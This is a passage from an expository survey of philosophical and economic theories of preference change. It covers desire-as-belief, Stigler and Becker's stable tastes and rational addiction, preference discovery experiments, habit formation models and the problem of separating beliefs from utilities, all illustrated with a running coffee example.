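- If her credence is 0.9, then coffee has 0.8 and no coffee has −7.2.
- Once she is certain of coffee, its desirability is 0.

The more she expects coffee, the less she would welcome news of it and the worse its absence would be. Bradley and Stefánsson give the example of surviving the day. If you are almost certain you will survive, hearing so would hardly excite you, but hearing that you won't would devastate you. They get the same result by asking what a person would give up to make something true, since nobody would give up much for what she already has. Plato's Socrates likewise held that we desire only what we lack.

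Lewis argued for Invariance by considering possibilities described in complete detail, including everything about what is good in them. In his example, pain is the only good thing and we are all about to be in agony for ever. He values that possibility highly, because its description includes the claim that pain is good. His own opinion that pain is bad only makes him think the possibility extremely unlikely. If the value of every fully detailed possibility is fixed like this, learning can't alter it. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a description would have to include a claim about whether it would be good for that very description to be true. People who think it would be good if it rained tomorrow don't need to believe in self-referential propositions like that. Douglas Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also thinks the proof rests on a false assumption, and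 argues that one can show this from ideas Lewis accepted.

The reply to Lewis depends on how we measure desirability. Once Ruth is certain of coffee, she still ranks a meeting with coffee 8 units above one without. Bradley and Stefánsson stress that her ranking of possibilities hasn't changed, only the numbers that represent it. So someone could measure desirability on a fixed scale, where each possibility keeps its value and the value of no news rises as Ruth's prospects improve. On that scale, learning *A* doesn't change the desirability of *A*, so step 3 is true and Lewis's proof works. Bradley and Stefánsson mention a similar reading but set it aside as non-standard.

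Ordinary talk of wanting doesn't clearly favour news value. A man married for thirty years can say that he still wants to be married to his wife, and he isn't hoping for news. Among the dogmas about desire that Lauria and Deonna say philosophers should re-examine is the principle that we can't desire what we think is already the case. Price's equation always agrees with Invariance, so it suits a fixed scale and conflicts with news value, which is the reverse of the original equation's problem.

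### More than two degrees of goodness

The original equation has another fault, unrelated to Invariance. It treats things as either good or not good. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that you are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, who fall overboard and are about to drown. Your credence that saving Ann would be good is, say, 0.95. You also find saving both about twice as desirable as saving Ann alone, in the sense that you would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and tossing a coin to decide whether both survive or neither does. The desire-as-belief thesis then requires your credence that saving both would be good to be about 1.9, but no credence can be higher than 1.

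To keep the thesis, you would have to be at most 50 percent sure that saving Ann would be good. With six friends in the water, the limit for each would be one in six. Price's version has the same problem, because a conditional credence can't be higher than 1 either.

The obvious repair is to allow degrees of goodness. John Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness. If there is coffee at the meeting, Ruth might give a credence of 0.5 to things being good to degree 0, 0.3 to degree 4 and 0.2 to degree 10. The desirability of coffee is then

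0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.2

The case of Ann and Bob is no longer a problem, because you can be almost certain that saving Ann would be good to one degree and that saving both would be much better.

Bradley and Stefánsson show that Broome's equation follows from Jeffrey's theory if we sort possibilities by how good they are. But if desirability is news value, the sorting has to change as Ruth learns more, because a possibility worth 4 to her as news may be worth less once she expects it. They think this supports Hájek and Pettit's idea that the content of "good" changes with the person's attitudes. They argue that, with this adjustment, a version of the desire-as-belief thesis with many degrees of goodness is also consistent with decision theory.

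### What the formal dispute settles

Lewis's proof rules out the simple equation for anyone who keeps both the meaning of "good" and the scale of desirability fixed, and the case of Ann and Bob rules it out for nearly everyone else. Broome's equation survives, but he thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept it. The equation doesn't settle their disagreement about what makes an outcome good. Humeans think it is ultimately people's desires, and anti-Humeans think it is something else.

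Lewis's disproof also doesn't settle whether wants and beliefs are different states. Bradley and Stefánsson read the desire-as-belief thesis as requiring rational people's desires to match their beliefs about what is good, and two things can match while remaining distinct. For example, a rational person who knows that the chance of rain is 70 percent has a credence of 0.7 in rain, but her credence is a fact about her and not about the weather. Smith, who defended the Humean theory, allowed that rationality might require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs, so even a proof of the thesis wouldn't have refuted Hume. Wants and beliefs could still be connected more loosely, in a way that no simple equation captures.

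Bradley and Stefánsson think the thesis needs no disproof as a description of actual people, because everyday experience shows that our desires are often confused. But everyday experience doesn't show how closely wants usually follow beliefs about value, or which tends to change first. To find out, psychologists would have to measure separately how good someone thinks a thing is and how much she wants it, and then try to change one of them. Suppose a barista persuades Ruth that espresso is one of the great pleasures of life, but she wants it no more than before until she has drunk twenty cups. Drinking it would then have increased her desire when the belief alone had not. If instead her opinion of espresso improved only after she had started to enjoy it, that would fit Griffin's Taste Model better than his Perception Model.

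## The view that basic tastes stay fixed while knowledge and skill change

George Stigler and Gary Becker (1977) proposed that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. The Latin title of their paper, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, means that there is no arguing about tastes. People usually take the saying as advice to stop arguing once two people turn out to like different things, but Stigler and Becker took it to mean that we don't argue about tastes for the same reason we don't argue about the mountains. If Ruth doesn't want espresso until she has drunk twenty cups of it, the cups must have changed something, but Stigler and Becker thought that saying they changed her tastes explains almost nothing.

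### Why assume that tastes stay fixed

Stigler and Becker wanted economists to assume that tastes are stable over time and similar between people, and to keep searching for differences in prices and incomes. An economist can always say that people have come to like coffee more if sales double, or less if sales halve. Because this explanation fits either result, it tells her very little, and it gives her an excuse to stop looking. Stigler and Becker's assumption is partly a rule of method, so it could be useful even if tastes do sometimes change.

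To apply the rule to acquired tastes, they needed a broad notion of price. On their theory, people use the goods they buy, along with their own time and skill, to produce at home the things they ultimately want. Ruth combines beans, hot water, ten minutes and a trained palate to produce an enjoyable cup of coffee. Nobody sells that enjoyment, but it has a shadow price, which is the cost to Ruth of producing one more unit of it. The shadow price falls when beans get cheaper or when she gets better at tasting coffee.

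### Consumption capital

The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music someone hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to grow. Stigler and Becker explained this without assuming that tastes change. In their model, a listener wants music appreciation, and how much she gets depends on the hours she listens and the consumption capital she has built up from past listening. Education can also add to this capital.

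They left the exact relationship open, but a simple version shows how it works:

*M* = *t*√*S*

Suppose an hour of the listener's time is worth 20. When she is a beginner, *S* is 1, so an hour produces one unit of appreciation at a price of 20. Years later, *S* is 4, so an hour produces two units at a price of 10 each. She wants appreciation as much as before, but consumes more of it because its price has halved.

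She now needs only half an hour of listening per unit of appreciation. Whether she listens for more hours depends on the elasticity of her demand, which measures how strongly the amount of appreciation she wants responds to the time each unit takes. With a constant elasticity *e*, halving that time multiplies her appreciation by 2^*e* and her hours by 2^(*e* − 1).

| Elasticity | Appreciation | Hours of listening |
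|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | 1.41 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 0.71 times as many |

A listener spends more and more time on music only if her demand for music appreciation is elastic, a result Stigler and Becker expected to surprise many readers.

The calculation leaves out the skill that an hour of listening also builds. That skill saves time later, and their model subtracts the value of the saving from the price. If a beginner's first hour saves her later time worth 5, her first unit of appreciation costs 15 instead of 20. The saving shrinks to nothing as she nears the end of her life, because she has fewer years left to use the skill. It therefore gives young people a stronger reason to listen than it gives old people.

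Stigler and Becker reversed the argument for harmful addictions. A heroin user wants euphoria, and each dose lowers the stock, *S*, that helps to produce it. If *S* falls from 4 to 1, the price of euphoria doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, the user ends up taking 1.41 times as much heroin but getting only 0.71 times as much euphoria, though his tastes have not changed. They concluded that inelastic demand causes heroin addiction, whereas most people would have said that the addiction makes demand inelastic.

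Some evidence links musical skill to broad listening. *Demand*, a chapter on the economics of the arts, reports Italian survey data in which people who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while non-musicians listened selectively to popular music. But people who already love music are more likely to take it up, so the survey doesn't show that skill came first.

The model fits the start of Ruth's story less well than the end. Stigler and Becker assume that more time always produces more appreciation, even for a beginner. On that assumption, a beginner may get little enjoyment for the time spent but can't find the experience unpleasant, whereas Ruth found coffee revolting at 18. One could add bitterness to the model as a drawback that practice reduces, but then we would want to know whether practice had changed the sensation or how much she minded it.

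### Hume on practice

Hume had described something like consumption capital in his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He thought that our feeling about a work of art is obscure and confused at first, and that with practice we come to notice its particular merits and faults. He illustrated fine discrimination with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap.

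This process differs from the one in his *Treatise*, where repetition calms the agitation that a strange taste causes. A person could get used to coffee without noticing anything new in it, or notice a great deal and still dislike it.

Ruth's trained palate may increase her enjoyment of good espresso but also reduce her enjoyment of the instant coffee she used to tolerate. Stigler and Becker could treat these as two separate products, but a single stock that makes every hour of consumption more rewarding can't explain why she enjoys instant coffee less. Hume also thought that practised critics with good sense and no prejudice set a standard for everyone else. Stigler and Becker made no such claim. They wrote that educated people consume more "good" music, but explained that "good" meant music educated people like.

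### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, developed the idea into a full model. Their consumer is rational in the sense that she follows a consistent plan to maximise her utility over her whole life. Her utility at any moment depends on her consumption of an addictive good, *c*, her consumption of everything else, and her stock of consumption capital, *S*. The stock changes at the rate

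d*S*/d*t* = *c* − δ*S* − *h*(*D*)

Consumption adds to the stock, a fraction δ of the stock fades in each period, and *h*(*D*) is the effect of any money *D* that the person spends to reduce the stock faster. Suppose Ruth spends nothing on this, drinks seven cups of coffee a week and loses a tenth of her stock each week. At a stock of 40, she gains 7 and loses 4, so the stock grows by 3. It levels off at 70, where she loses as much as she gains. If she gives up coffee, the stock fades away.

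Becker and Murphy call Ruth potentially addicted to coffee if drinking more now makes her drink more later. Her past cups have to make another cup more rewarding, but that isn't sufficient, because a rational person also considers the future harm from today's cup. People who discount the future heavily are therefore more prone to harmful addictions. When past consumption raises present consumption strongly enough, there is a tipping point. Someone whose accumulated past consumption is below it drifts towards abstaining, while someone above it consumes more and more. A soldier who takes heroin under extreme stress might pass the tipping point and stay addicted after he comes home. Becker and Murphy's model also implies that people must end strong addictions abruptly if they end them at all.

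Becker and Murphy treat addicts as looking ahead, which can be tested. If smokers hear that cigarettes will cost more next year, they should cut down now, because smoking now would leave them wanting more cigarettes when the price is high. Smokers who ignore the future wouldn't react until the price rose. Becker and Murphy cite the response to the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking as evidence of foresight. By one estimate, cigarette consumption per person was down 34 percent eleven years later. Smoking rates among men aged 21 to 24 fell by over a third between 1964 and 1975, though the health risks were decades away for them.

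These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that most smokers ignored the future. They are much weaker evidence on whether tastes are fixed, because a smoker whose tastes change with every cigarette could also foresee the change and act on it.

### Discovering a taste one already has

If Ruth has built up consumption capital, she enjoys her twentieth cup more than she did her first. Under the discovered preference hypothesis, which the economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996, she was instead discovering a preference she already had, and a good espresso would have pleased her from the beginning.

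Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018), in *Preference Discovery*, asked whether a rational person would ever finish discovering her tastes. One of them had assumed for years that she wouldn't like celeriac, then tried it and liked it. In their model, Alice has fixed tastes but only rough guesses about what they are. To make learning as easy as possible, they assumed that she learns exactly how much she likes a food from one reasonable helping and never forgets.

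Alice may still never learn all her tastes, because trying something new means giving up something she already knows she likes. She will do so only if she expects to gain enough from it later. She is less likely to try a good if she is impatient, poor, risk-averse or near the end of her life, or if the good is rare, expensive or impossible to sample in small amounts. She is also less likely to try it if she doesn't initially expect to like it much.

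To test this, Delaney and colleagues ran an online experiment with 646 people. In every round, each player had a budget to spend on bread and whichever of ten imaginary fruits were available. Every unit cost the same, and bread was always worth 65 points a unit. The computer gave each fruit a hidden, fixed value between 50 and 80 points for each player. Players saw a starting guess for each fruit, which was the true value plus a random error of up to 25 points for some players and up to 49 for others. Once a player bought a whole unit, the computer replaced the guess with the true value. Players had either 10 or 20 rounds and were paid for the points they earned.

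Suppose a player guesses that a fruit is worth 55 points when it is worth 78, and bread is worth 65. Buying the fruit instead of bread seems to lose 10 points, but it would gain 13 each time. A player who never buys the fruit never learns this. If the guess is 78 and the true value is 55, the player buys the fruit once, sees the mistake and goes back to bread. People therefore tend to correct guesses that are too high but keep those that are too low.

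The results followed this pattern:

| | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Players who had tried every good | 16% | 50% |
| Players who had learned the value of every good better than bread | 26% | 58% |
| Average error in players' beliefs at the end | −2.9 points | −2.0 points |
| Earnings in the last round, as a share of the maximum possible | 90.7% | 95.4% |

The average error at the start was close to zero. By the end, about a third of the players in each group had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but had missed at least one that really was better. Their beliefs gave them no reason to try it, so more rounds might not have helped. Their choices would look stable to an observer, who might conclude that they knew what they liked. Undiscovered values caused only some of the lost earnings. In 21 percent of choices, players bought a fruit they had already tried when they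 knew that another available good was worth more.

Because the computer assigned the values, the experiment shows how people search for fixed tastes, but not whether real tastes are fixed. Alice is also an odd model for acquired tastes because she learns everything from her first helping. If she disliked her first espresso, she would be right never to order another. The discovery view can explain why people need many cups to acquire the taste only if their learning is slower or noisier than Alice's.

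More consistent choices also don't necessarily show that people have discovered what they like. Delaney and colleagues cite experiments in which people's choices between gambles grew more consistent only when they saw the outcomes, as we would expect if they were learning from experience. But Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, had 308 people choose from the same 15 sets of lotteries five times without any feedback, and nearly twice as many chose consistently at the end as at the beginning. Because they never saw the outcomes, they can't have discovered how much they enjoyed them, and may simply have got better at making the decision.

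### Learning from things that come together

We are slow to learn what we like partly because we seldom experience things one at a time. In *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) model a consumer with fixed tastes who observes only how much she enjoyed a whole bundle of goods, with some random noise. She estimates the value of each good from her past bundles by linear regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several causes.

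Suppose coffee gives Ruth 5 units of enjoyment and a croissant gives her 3, but she believes the reverse. Every morning she has both, expects 8 units from breakfast, and on average gets them. Her two mistakes cancel out, so breakfast gives her no reason to correct either, though a coffee on its own would.

A seller who knew Ruth's mistakes could preserve them by always selling her the coffee and croissant together. The seller could even make one mistake worse, because if the pair turns out better than Ruth expected because she had underrated the coffee, she may give some of the credit to the croissant, which she already overrates. Della Lena and colleagues show that a seller who doesn't know her tastes can still slow her learning by offering the combinations that dominate her past consumption, and speed it up by breaking up those combinations. They suggest that recommendation systems that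 favour popular products slow learning. These results are mathematical and depend on people learning roughly as a statistician would.

The model can also produce shifting and locally inconsistent evaluations, which psychologists have often taken as a sign that people construct their preferences as they go along. In the model, the consumer's tastes stay fixed and only her estimates of them change. If even unstable evaluations are compatible with fixed tastes, it is hard to say what evidence would rule fixed tastes out.

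### What could show that tastes had changed

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, a Mises Daily article that borrows Stigler and Becker's title, Callahan (2001) argues that the two economists rule out changes in taste by definition. If someone liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year, we would ordinarily say that his tastes have changed, but Stigler and Becker call it a change in consumption capital.

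Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove their thesis directly, and defended it by comparing it with the alternative. Tastes can change in any direction, but a change in price has a predictable effect. If the price of something rises and people receive enough money to compensate, they will buy less of it. An explanation based on shadow prices can therefore turn out to be wrong. Becker and Murphy likewise said that they differ in more than wording from economists who say that addicts' preferences change. Many of those economists describe an addict as several personalities fighting for control, whereas Becker and Murphy describe one person with one plan, who will cut down when she expects prices to rise.

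This is a good defence of particular models, but it gives less support to the general thesis. In *Choice at Finite Capacity*, Bhandari (2026) derives the same law of demand for consumers who can process only limited information, and the derivation works even if something arbitrary replaces their preferences. He credits the spirit of this idea to a 1962 paper by Becker himself. If people would buy less at higher prices with or without stable tastes, then the fact that they buy less is weak evidence that their tastes are stable.

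Economists could also have kept the assumption of fixed tastes whichever way the evidence on addiction went, because models that share the assumption made different predictions. In 1977 Stigler and Becker expected taxes on harmful addictive goods to have relatively little effect on how much addicts use. In 1988 Becker and Murphy, who also assumed stable tastes, concluded that in the long run demand for addictive goods responds more to price than demand for other goods. They cited research in which even small changes in liquor taxes had a large effect on deaths from cirrhosis, which heavy drinking often causes. This doesn't quite refute the earlier prediction, since the taxes may have stopped people from becoming heavy drinkers.

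Consumption capital lets the theory accommodate still more cases. Becker and Murphy allowed events such as stress to change a person's stock directly, partly because otherwise all teenagers who had never smoked would start with the same stock of zero. Becker (1996), in *Accounting for Tastes*, distinguished personal capital, which comes from past experiences, from social capital, which comes from other people's influence. Ruth's stomach bug could count as an event that eliminated her coffee capital overnight, even though she lost no knowledge or skill and could presumably still tell a light roast from a dark one. If her capital fell anyway, "capital" is just another name for how much she likes coffee.

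Economists can avoid this by measuring the capital separately. They could test how well people tell coffees apart before and after a month of drinking coffee. If some people came to like coffee without getting better at the test, learning anything about coffee or paying less for it, skill wouldn't explain why they now like it.

Even then, the disagreement would be partly about description. In the 1977 model, *S* helps to produce appreciation, and the listener's desire for appreciation never changes. In the 1988 model, *S* is part of the utility function. Makris describes the later model as one of habit formation, in which past consumption makes future consumption more valuable, which sounds much like a change of taste. Both descriptions fit the same equation. Ruth's ranking of coffee against tea has changed, but her ranking of "coffee after twelve years of practice" against tea may have been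 the same all along. Richard Bradley discusses Becker's position in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*.

Stigler and Becker's claim that people have similar tastes is harder to defend by redescription. They wrote that they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. If Ruth's brother had drunk the same coffee for the same twelve years and still hated it, they would have to find a difference in his skill, information or the prices he faced, or accept that his tastes had always differed from hers.

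## The view that tastes themselves change

Stigler and Becker complained that an appeal to changing tastes can explain anything. One answer is to specify in advance how tastes will change, so that the explanation can turn out to be wrong.

### Habit formation

Pollak (1970), in *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions*, let past consumption shift present utility. Suppose Ruth drinks *x* cups of coffee and *y* cups of tea in a week. In a simple model of this kind, her utility for the week is

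*a* log(*x* − *b*) + (1 − *a*) log *y*

where *b* is β times the number of coffees she drank last week. She treats the first *b* cups as a necessity, so the more coffee she drank last week, the more she needs now.

Let *a* be 0.25 and β be 0.8, and suppose she can afford 16 cups a week, with coffee and tea at the same price. She does best by buying the coffee she needs and then spending a quarter of the remaining money on more coffee. In her first week she has no habit, so she buys 4 coffees and 12 teas. In the second week *b* is 3.2 and she buys 6.4 coffees. In the third she buys 7.84, and she eventually settles at 10.

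Her budget, the prices and her information are the same as in the first week. But she used to prefer 4 coffees and 12 teas to 10 coffees and 6 teas, and now she has the opposite preference. The model also predicts that a single week without coffee would take her back to 4 cups. That is surely too fast, but the prediction is testable.

In 1971 the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker conjectured that people with shifting tastes still have a stable long-run utility function, which describes what they choose once their habits have settled. This is true of Ruth. Whatever the prices and her budget, she ends up spending 62.5 percent of her money on coffee, just as she would if she had no habits and *a* had always been 0.625. If it were true of everyone, economists could treat long-run tastes as fixed even when short-run tastes change, but Pollak's *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*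 gives a counterexample.

Models like this describe dependence better than acquired taste. In *An Optimising Model for Monetary Policy Analysis* (1998), a parameter γ measures the strength of habit. When γ is 0, past consumption is irrelevant, and when γ is 1, people care only about how their consumption compares with what they are used to. A coffee drinker with γ equal to 1 gets no lasting benefit from moving up to ten cups a week. Similarly, in Ruth's formula, any given number of cups is worth less to her once she has the habit.

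Ruth's purchases alone can't show that she enjoys coffee less. We could add a bonus to her utility that depends only on how much coffee she drank last week. She can't change what she drank last week, so if she plans only one week at a time, the bonus has no effect on what she buys. The same purchases are therefore consistent with Ruth loving coffee more than ever or needing ten cups to feel as good as she once did on four.

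### Institutions

Ruth's tastes could depend on the economy she lives in as well as on her own past. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) reviewed models and evidence from fields including experimental economics, anthropology and history. He argued that markets and other economic institutions influence people's tastes, values and psychological dispositions, and how they frame their choices. If he is right, people's preferences affect how an economy works and are also affected by it. In *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences*, for example, people form their attitudes to risk through exposure to risky markets.

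Bowles used "preferences" in a broad sense, and some of what he included is closer to belief. For example, how a person frames a choice depends partly on what kind of situation she thinks she is in. The same difficulty affects an experiment in Carpenter's *Endogenous Social Preferences* (2005). People showed less concern for others when the setting was more anonymous or when they had to compete in a market. Carpenter concluded that competition encourages opportunism and that the market itself makes people less concerned with others. But a person might care about fairness as much as ever and still act selfishly because she expects competitors to take advantage of her.

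Endogenous preferences also make it harder to say which institutions are good. Economists often judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, but if the policy changes those preferences, they have to decide which preferences to judge it by. Hargreaves Heap (2024), in *What to Do about Preference Change?*, calls preference change a "blind spot" for economics and recommends drawing on philosophy and politics to deal with it.

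### Bradley's three models

Habit models predict how much coffee Ruth will drink, but they don't separate her beliefs from her desires. Richard Bradley's *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* compares three ways of revising preferences that separate the two.

Suppose Ruth is in an unfamiliar café. Tea is worth 2 to her, espresso from fresh beans 6, and espresso from stale beans −4. Her credence that the beans are fresh is 0.5, so the espresso's expected value is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1, and she prefers tea. The models differ in how she could come to prefer the espresso.

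| Model | What changes | Credence in fresh beans | Value if fresh | Value if stale | Value of espresso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 0.5 | 6 | −4 | 1 |
| Classical conditioning | Information | 0.9 | 6 | −4 | 5 |
| Jeffrey conditioning | Information and prior beliefs | 0.8 | 6 | −4 | 4 |
| Generalised conditioning | Basic desires too | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

In classical conditioning, Ruth learns a fact and responds in line with her earlier beliefs. She notices a recent roasting date on the bag. She already thought that beans with a recent date were 90 percent likely to be fresh, so her credence that these beans are fresh rises to 0.9. Her opinion of roasting dates and her basic desires stay the same.

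Jeffrey conditioning allows for experiences that change a person's credences without making her certain of anything. Ruth catches a smell as she opens the door and becomes 80 percent confident that the beans are fresh, though she couldn't say exactly what she learned. Bradley also uses this model for changes in prior beliefs. Ruth might decide, without new evidence, that her lifelong suspicion of cafés near railway stations was a prejudice. Her basic desires again stay the same.

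In generalised conditioning, Ruth's basic desires can change as well. Suppose she has come to like bitterness, which makes any espresso worth 4 more to her. She orders one although she is no more confident about the beans than before. Her beliefs can change at the same time, but they don't have to.

Becker could try to redescribe this last case as a change of belief. Bradley replies that the beliefs we would have to invent to keep tastes fixed may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. Generalised conditioning also restricts what else can happen when a taste changes. If Ruth's new liking is for bitterness, and the rest of her attitudes stay the same given that a drink is bitter, every drink she knows to be bitter should become more attractive by the same amount. If she still can't stand tonic water, "a liking for bitterness" was the wrong description of her new taste.

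The model doesn't specify when or why a basic desire will change. In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley treats a change of preference as a judgment, a matter of making up one's mind. That suits a choice of career better than a taste for coffee, since Ruth can decide to drink espresso but can't decide to enjoy it. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2013) argues that the Bayesian model is unrealistic and neglects an important way preferences change.

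### When different properties come to matter

Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, suggest one reason why preferences change without new information. Every option has many properties, but only some of them motivate a person at a given time. A wine drinker may know about a wine's acidity and oak without caring about either. If she starts to care, her preferences can change even though her beliefs haven't.

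In one model, each dimension has a fixed value function, and a person compares options by adding up their values on the dimensions that currently matter to her. Suppose Ruth chooses her morning coffee by cheapness and convenience. Instant coffee scores 3 for cheapness and 2 for convenience, and espresso scores 1 for each, so she prefers instant by 5 to 2. She knows that espresso has a more complex flavour, but flavour doesn't yet affect her choice. When it starts to matter to her, it adds 6 to espresso's score and nothing to instant's, so she prefers espresso by 8 to 5. During a week of exams, flavour might stop mattering to her, and she would go back to instant.

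Dietrich and List derive this formula from two assumptions. The first is that a person is indifferent between options that are alike in every dimension that matters to her. The second is, roughly, that a new dimension can change her preference between two options only if they differ in that dimension. They prove that if at least three dimensions can influence her, her preferences satisfy both assumptions exactly when they fit a sum of this kind.

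They think new information doesn't satisfactorily explain many familiar changes, such as when a businessman survives a plane crash and then devotes his life to charity. They also point out that dimensions can stop mattering. Someone who grows rich may no longer care how a policy affects the poor, though she remembers everything she knew about poverty. If a change consisted of learning, it would be hard to reverse without forgetting.

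But the value functions themselves never change. If bitterness is worth −3 to Ruth, she can stop minding it because it no longer matters to her, but she can't come to love it. Strohmaier and Messerli make a similar objection to a later version of the theory, in which the way a person weighs sets of properties against each other stays fixed. They add that this fixed weighing is much like a preference, so the theory doesn't really explain how basic preferences change. Like Stigler and Becker's theory, it explains surface changes by something stable underneath.

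### Commitment

Strohmaier and Messerli propose an explanation for why the same experience changes one person's preferences and not another's. For example, Doyle and Paris both study medicine and prefer it to physics equally strongly. Both watch a patient die, and it affects them equally, but Doyle switches to physics while Paris stays in medicine.

Strohmaier and Messerli explain the difference by commitment, which is how resistant a preference is to change, as distinct from how strong it is. A fickle lover can want someone intensely and want someone else two days later. Most people would make little effort to have $1,010 in the bank instead of $1,000, but reversing that preference would take something like a religious conversion.

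In their model, an experience suggests a new preference and has a certain intensity. A person's preferences change only if the intensity is greater than her total commitment to the preferences she would have to give up. If they change, she adopts the new ranking that gives up the least commitment. Suppose the patient's death has an intensity of 7, and the commitment to preferring medicine is 6 for Doyle and 8 for Paris. Only Doyle switches.

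The model fits sudden conversions better than acquired tastes. If Ruth's commitment to preferring tea is 4 and each pleasant cup of coffee has an intensity of 1, no single cup can change her preference, and neither can twenty unless their effects add up or each one weakens her commitment. It would also be easy to assign commitments after seeing who switched. Strohmaier and Messerli accept that testing the model might require measuring an experience's intensity independently of its effect on preferences, and they suggest measuring how pleasant or unpleasant it was.

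### What choices can't reveal

All these models distinguish changes in belief from changes in desire, but it can be impossible to tell from people's choices which of the two has changed. Economists call this the identification problem.

Suppose Ruth has to pack a drink for tomorrow's picnic, and thinks that hot and cold weather are equally likely. Iced coffee would be worth 10 to her on a hot day and 0 on a cold one. A flask of hot coffee would be worth 4 on a hot day and 8 on a cold one. The expected values are

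- iced coffee: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
- hot coffee: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6

so she packs the flask. Now imagine another woman, Nadia, whose credence in hot weather is 0.8. To get her utilities, multiply Ruth's by 0.625 for a hot day and by 2.5 for a cold one.

| | Ruth | Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in hot weather | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Iced coffee, hot day / cold day | 10 / 0 | 6.25 / 0 |
| Hot coffee, hot day / cold day | 4 / 8 | 2.5 / 20 |
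| Expected value of iced coffee | 5 | 5 |
| Expected value of hot coffee | 6 | 6 |

Nadia expects a hot day but cares much more about what she drinks if it turns out cold. Adding other drinks would not help us tell her apart from Ruth, as long as their utilities for those drinks differ by the same factors. Tsakas (2023) gives the general rule in *Belief identification by proxy*. We can replace a person's credences with any others that rule out the same possibilities, provided we multiply the utilities in each state of the world by the old credence divided by the new one. The two changes cancel out, so even a complete record of the person's preferences between such options fits many pairs of beliefs and desires.

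The same problem arises when choices change. If Ruth starts packing iced coffee, she may have become more confident that the weather will be hot, or she may now care more about what she drinks when it is.

Savage's theory avoids the difficulty by assuming that an outcome is worth the same to a person whichever state of the world she is in. If that is true of money, we can measure her credences by offering her bets. Tsakas gives a case where it is probably false. A man is paralysed by a neurological illness, and we want to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, her credence in his recovery must be 0.9. But she might value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If it were worth nine times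 as much to her in that case, her credence would be only 0.5. Savage acknowledged the problem in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, writing that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Some theorists have replied that any pair of credences and utilities is acceptable if it predicts what a person chooses. Predicting choices may be enough for selling picnic drinks. But Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, points out that an investor who consults a property expert wants to know what the expert thinks will happen to house prices, not whether the expert would buy a house.

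The identification problem doesn't show that wants and beliefs are the same state. Ruth and Nadia do differ, and we could probably find out how by asking each of them about the weather.

### Breaking the tie

Asking people is the simplest solution, but they may lie or be mistaken about themselves. Physiological measurements could help check their answers. If Nadia cares so much about cold days, her heart might race when one comes and she finds only iced coffee in her bag. But she also thought a cold day was unlikely, so her heart might be racing from surprise. A bodily response can depend on both beliefs and desires, just as a choice does.

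Giving people information before they choose sometimes helps, as offering Ruth decaffeinated coffee would on exam night. Suppose we tell her in the café that the beans are stale. If she had ordered the espresso only because of the roasting date, we would have to pay her to drink it, but not if she had come to like bitterness. This works if money is worth the same to her whatever the state of the beans. At the picnic, we have nothing we know to be worth the same whatever the weather, and a forecast wouldn't help us tell Ruth from Nadia. If both updated on it in the standard way, their odds of hot weather would change by the same factor, and they would still make the same choices. According to Tsakas, a more elaborate method by the economist Jay Lu can identify credences from how people respond to information, but it may require a lot of data.

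Tsakas's own solution is to ask about something else, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the paralysed man is in a trial of a new drug, and his wife knows that he has a 50 percent chance of getting the drug and a 50 percent chance of getting a placebo. We can find her credence in his recovery without treatment in three steps:

1. Offer her bets about which treatment he got, to be settled only if he recovers, and other bets to be settled only if he doesn't. Within each set of bets his health is the same whether she wins or loses, so it can't distort the odds she accepts. Say her bets imply a 0.2 chance that he got the placebo if he recovers and a 0.6 chance if he doesn't.
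2. These figures have to average out to the 0.5 chance she was told. If *r* is her overall credence that he will recover, then 0.2*r* + 0.6(1 − *r*) = 0.5, so *r* is 0.25.
3. Her credence that he recovers and got the placebo is therefore 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of a placebo gives 0.1, her credence that he would recover without the drug.

This still assumes that once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he got. But that is much easier to believe than that she doesn't care whether he recovers. It also assumes that she updates her beliefs consistently, though Tsakas thinks researchers could correct for the errors of people who don't. If no trial is available, we could tell her that a doctor has predicted recovery and that there is a 50 percent chance the doctor is a charlatan.

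### Recent work on patterns of choice

Economists have also looked for signs of changing tastes in sequences of choices. Pramanik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences*, uses a condition that distinguishes learning about a fixed taste from a change of taste. If Ruth is only learning how much she likes espresso, her estimate today must equal the average of the estimates she expects to have later. Suppose she thinks espresso is equally likely to be worth 6 or −2 to her. Her estimate is now 2. After a few cups it may be 6 or −2, but she can't expect it to rise on average, because then she should already have raised it.

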